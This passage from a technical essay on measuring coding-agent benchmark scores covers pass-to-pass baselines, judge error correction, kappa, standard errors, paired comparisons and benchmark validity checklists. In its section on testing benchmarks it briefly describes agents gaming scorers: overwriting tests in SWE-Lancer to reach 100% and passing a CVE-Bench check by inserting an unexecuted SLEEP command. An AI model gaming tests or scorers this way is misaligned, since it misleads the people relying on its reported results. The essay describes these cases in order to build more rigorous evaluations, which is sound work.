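Tran and colleagues are too generous in interpreting the gap between the two scores as substantial partial progress. Of the 1,299 tests in the evaluation, 736 are pass-to-pass, so an agent that changed nothing should pass about 57% of them, as long as the tests can load without the new code. Five of the six agents scored lower. They probably broke working code in many tasks, or made whole groups of tests fail at once through a bad import. Bad imports account for between 20% and 36% of failed tasks, depending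 on the agent.

A partial score therefore needs a baseline. For GNN-AutoGL, a good one is the score of a stored example that the agent returns unchanged.

### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric breaks a task into criteria that a person or a language model marks one by one. The EXP-Bench tasks contain 12,737 criteria, about 28 per task. *UpBench* (2025), which uses freelance jobs, reports both the share of jobs that meet every required criterion and the average share of criteria met. These two scores apply the all-correct rule and partial credit, with a grader in place of the Python script.

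Judges make random errors as well as systematic ones. *Veritas* (2026) examined 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that scores answers with a model judge. On 72 of them, the judge gave different verdicts on identical input, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer after a change of wording. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026) reports a better result on a narrower job, with an evaluation agent that detected faulty pipeline decisions with an F1 of 0.919.

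The raw percentage of agreement between a judge and a person can be misleading. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect human grader 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a program. In this example both are 0.9, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

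Human raters don't always agree either. Tran and colleagues asked pairs of machine-learning engineers whether 25 existing software changes counted as machine-learning operations work, and kappa was only 0.50. The pairs agreed every time when asked whether the tests for ten tasks covered the stated requirements. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that rubric items should be specific, such as "Does any test label affect training?" rather than "Is the evaluation sound?"

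If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates from a sample that people have graded, a simple correction is possible. Let $q$ be the share of programs the judge passes, $a$ the share of correct programs it passes and $b$ the share of incorrect programs it passes. The true share of correct programs is

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, a measured score of 50% corresponds to a true score of 47%, and a measured score of 90% corresponds to a true score of 94%. The same judge therefore scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low. The error rates may also differ between agents, so the graded sample should include programs from each agent.

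A judge might also favour models related to it. In GABench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges whether each final answer is right, and Tan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest overall success rate, at 37.7% compared with 34.5% for GPT-5-mini. This isn't evidence of bias, but regrading a sample with another company's model would be an easy way to test for it.

GNN-AutoGL hardly needs a judge, because a program can read the dropout rate from a model more reliably and at lower cost. A judge is more useful for questions without a fixed answer, such as whether a class the agent wrote itself is a GCN.

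### How much of a difference is chance

Even with perfect checks, a score depends on which problems are in the benchmark and on what the agent happens to write. For scores between 0 and 1 with average $m$ on $n$ independent problems, the standard error can't be larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.484 \times 0.516}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

using GraphTeam's result of 48.4% on 200 problems. It reaches this limit of 3.5 points when every program gets either full marks or nothing, and it is lower when many programs earn partial credit.

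Li and colleagues report that GraphTeam scores 46.9% without documentation, 1.5 points lower than with it. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 5.0 points, so the published totals are not enough to tell whether documentation helped. The 4.1-point difference for retries is just as uncertain. GraphTeam's 13.9-point lead over ChatDev is at least 2.8 standard errors, and the effect of removing the stored examples is far too large to be explained by this kind of chance variation.

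#### Comparing the same problems

Both versions of GraphTeam attempted the same 200 problems, so the evaluator can make a paired comparison by subtracting one version's score from the other's on each problem. The average difference is still 1.5 points, but its standard error now depends only on how much the differences vary. Variation in problem difficulty that affects both versions equally no longer increases it.

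Here are two invented sets of results that would both produce a gap of 1.5 points, with four fields per problem:

| | Small, consistent changes | Large, mixed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in both versions | 180 problems | 157 problems |
| Full version better | 16 problems, by one field | 23 problems, by full marks |
| Full version worse | 4 problems, by one field | 20 problems, by full marks |
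| Average difference | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error | 0.55 points | 3.3 points |

The difference in the left-hand column is 2.7 standard errors, which is good evidence that documentation helps, but in the right-hand column it is less than half a standard error. Anyone with the 200 pairs of scores could work out which case is closer to the truth. Without pairing, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 1.5 points could require about 17,400 problems. About 210 would be enough with pairing if the scores varied as they do in the left-hand column.

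In a similar case from MLOps-Bench, GPT-5.5 completed 31.2% of tasks in Codex and 16.9% with the base agent. The two 95% intervals overlap slightly, but both agents attempted the same tasks, so the overlap doesn't show that the difference could easily be chance.

#### Repeated runs

An agent may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. With $m$ runs of each of $n$ problems, the standard error is

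$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between problems and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same problem. More runs reduce only the second part. If the variances are 0.15 and 0.10, one run of 200 problems has a standard error of 3.5 points, five runs bring it to 2.9, and no number of runs can bring it below 2.7. Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison, where most of the variation between problems cancels out.

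*When Agents Fail* runs each task four times, using the average as its main result and the best run as a secondary one. This is sensible because a user who runs an agent once can expect average performance.

GraphTeam's score could also vary with the stored example it uses, because one example may serve all 200 problems. Measuring this variation would require rebuilding the store for each repeat, not just rerunning the test.

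#### Problems that share a template

The formulas above assume independent problems. When problems resemble one another, an agent tends to get them right or wrong together, so each one adds less information. For groups of $c$ problems with a correlation of $\rho$ between scores in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (c-1)\rho$. If 200 problems came from 20 templates, ten from each, and $\rho$ were 0.3, the factor would be 3.7. The benchmark would be about as informative as 54 independent problems, and a standard error of 3.5 points would become 6.8.

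The interval for Codex on MLOps-Bench is wider than the 24.6% to 37.8% that the simple formula gives for 187 independent tasks, possibly because the tasks come from only 29 software projects.

GNN-AutoGL has a single template, so the problem is worse and the correction can't fix it. The standard error of 3.5 points reflects the uncertainty from putting new values in the same blanks. It can't account for differently worded requests, because the benchmark never varies the wording. Ten templates with 20 problems each would take no more compute and support a much broader claim.

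### Testing the benchmark before the agents

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for benchmarks of this kind. Its two main requirements are task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the scorer passes an attempt if and only if it completes the task. The final part covers reporting.

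Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found task-validity problems in seven, outcome-validity problems in seven, and incomplete reporting in all ten. In the airline section of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, because the right response to an impossible request was to leave the database unchanged. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100%. In OSWorld, by contrast, changes to live websites made one agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low.

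Their example from CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, resembles the problem of declared and effective values. One kind of attack makes a database pause by running a `SLEEP` command. The scorer looked for the word `SLEEP` in the database's log, so an agent could pass by including the command where it would never run. This inflated the measured success by 32.5%. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a simulated tool reports a successful write that no code performs, and the grader accepts the tool's message as proof.

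Much of the checklist applies directly to GNN-AutoGL:

| Advice | What it means for the Cora request |
|---|---|
| State software versions in the prompt | Name AutoGL 0.4.0 and the backend |
| Clear out old files between tasks | Delete saved models and predictions, so that a program can't get credit for an earlier one's output |
| Keep the agent away from the answers | Remove the test labels and hide the scorer's files |
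| Run an automatic solver | Confirm that a reference program gets full marks on all 200 problems |
| Look into odd results in trial runs | If every agent fails with one dataset, suspect the task |
| Prevent success by listing every answer | Require one final model, so that an agent can't train one for each plausible dropout rate |
| Report statistical significance | Publish intervals and paired differences |
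| Include simple baselines | Score an empty program and an unedited stored example |

A reference program that gets full marks shows only that the scorer accepts one correct answer, so the evaluator also has to confirm that the scorer rejects wrong ones. *Veritas* removed one block of changes from the reference solution to each of 106 programming tasks in DeepSWE, and the official tests still gave 36 of the incomplete solutions full marks. The equivalent for GNN-AutoGL is to change one field at a time in each reference program. Five fields and 200 problems make 1,000 programs, which would take less than two hours to run if they all used Cora.

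Failed attempts are also worth reading. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failing verdicts from five benchmarks and found 15.3% of them wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In most of these cases the scorer had rejected acceptable work, and in the rest the task was broken. The audit covered only failing verdicts, so it doesn't measure how often the same scorers passed bad work.

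Language models can do some of this checking. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 flagged at least one major issue in 686 of 3,337 agent tasks (20.6%). A person should confirm the model's findings before anyone drops a task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares the instructions, reference solution, scorer and environment with one another, because a fault may appear only when two of them conflict. GNN-AutoGL's example request, with two hidden dimensions for a 2-layer GCN, has this type of fault, which is only noticeable after reading AutoGL's code.

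*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applied the checklist to machine-learning research tasks. A separate evaluation agent computes each score on test data that the working agent never sees, using standard code instead of the working agent's own. Another agent looks for attempts to game the evaluation, and the project compared its judgments with people's. Trial runs exposed several shortcuts, which the final protocol blocks.

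### One program from start to verdict

A complete evaluation begins with an unambiguous request. An improved version of the Cora task would be: "Using AutoGL 0.4.0 with PyTorch Geometric, train a 2-layer GCN on Cora's standard split, with a hidden dimension of 128 and a dropout of 0.6. Save the model and its test predictions." This request has five fields: dataset, model, number of layers, hidden dimension and dropout.

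Before testing agents, the evaluator runs a reference program 30 times to find the normal range of accuracy. Suppose the average is 81.5% and the standard deviation is 0.7 points. A range that should contain a new run is

$$81.5 \pm t \times 0.7 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{30}}$$

where $t$ depends on how often the evaluator can accept a false alarm. For 95% coverage, $t$ is 2.05 and the range is 80.0% to 83.0%. That is too narrow for a benchmark with 200 problems, because about ten correct programs would fall outside their ranges by chance. For 99.9% coverage, $t$ is 3.66 and the range is 78.9% to 84.1%, which would give a false alarm about once in five full evaluations. Agents can also choose their own learning rates and stopping rules, so it is safer to base the range on several different correct programs.

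Now suppose an agent submits a program that crashes on a misspelled dataset name. It reads the error, corrects the name and tries again. The second version passes AutoGL a dictionary with 2 layers, a hidden dimension of 128 and a `drop_out` of 0.6, where the library expects `dropout`. The harness records the following:

| Check | Requirement | Result | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | A saved model and 1,000 predictions within three attempts | Both present after the second attempt | Yes |
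| Dataset | The loading function receives `cora` | `cora` | Yes |
| Model | Graph convolution layers | Graph convolution layers | Yes |
| Layers | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Hidden dimension | First weight matrix has 128 columns | 128 | Yes |
| Dropout | Training sets about 60% of values to zero | 0% | No |
| Parameter count | 184,455 | 184,455 | Yes |
| Split | 140, 500 and 1,000 documents with no overlap | As required | Yes |
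| Use of test labels | Shuffling them leaves the trained weights unchanged | Unchanged | Yes |
| Test accuracy | 78.9% to 84.1%, from labels the program can't read | 80.9% | Yes |

To measure dropout, the harness compares the values before and after each dropout step during training. The hidden layer alone has 2,708 × 128 values, so a rate of 0.5 would be easy to distinguish from 0.6. In this case the values are the same before and after, because AutoGL ignored the misspelled setting.

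The parameter count partly repeats the checks on layers and hidden dimension, but it can also reveal a layer that the harness missed, such as the extra one that can result from the two hidden dimensions in the original request. Neither the count nor the accuracy, which is well within the normal range, shows that dropout is missing.

The program gets four of its five fields right, so its partial credit is 0.8 and its all-correct score is 0.

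Different checks should affect the score differently. The evaluator should give a program zero if it used test labels or never trained a model, whatever its settings. An unusual accuracy or an unexpected parameter count should lead to an inspection instead. The accuracy can result from a legitimate choice or from chance, and the parameter count can differ because a correct GCN without bias terms has 184,320 parameters.

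### What to report

All of this fits in a short table but not in a single percentage. The table below is for an invented agent on 200 problems with five fields each.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Execution rate | 75% on the first attempt, 85% within three attempts |
| Field accuracy among running programs | Dataset 99%, model 98%, layers 90%, hidden dimension 92%, dropout 81% |
| Partial credit | 78.2% |
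| All-correct rate | 64% (95% interval 57% to 70%) |
| Invalid evaluations | Number of programs that used test labels or invented a result |
| Baselines | Scores of an empty program and an unedited stored example |
| Retries | Three attempts in total, with error messages but no scores |
| Harness | Name, version, prompts, tools and time limit |
| Software | Versions of Python, AutoGL, the backend and the language model |
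| Runs | Number of runs per problem, and whether each run rebuilt the stored examples |
| Cost | $0.20 per problem, $0.31 per all-correct program |
| Scorer errors | Number of verdicts that people checked, and how many were wrong |

The all-correct rate is the best headline figure for this kind of task, and the entries above it break down the other 36%. Crashes account for 15 points and wrong fields for 21, with dropout the field most often wrong.

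A report also needs to define what it counts as cost. Kon and colleagues count the tokens of the main language model but leave out computing costs and any other models the agent calls. On tasks that train large networks, the omitted costs could easily be most of the total. They also found little relation between an agent's cost and its performance, so a reader can't estimate one from the other.

The evaluator should also publish the result of every check on every problem, along with the programs. Other researchers can then make paired comparisons with their own agents and rescore the old programs when someone finds a mistake in the scorer.
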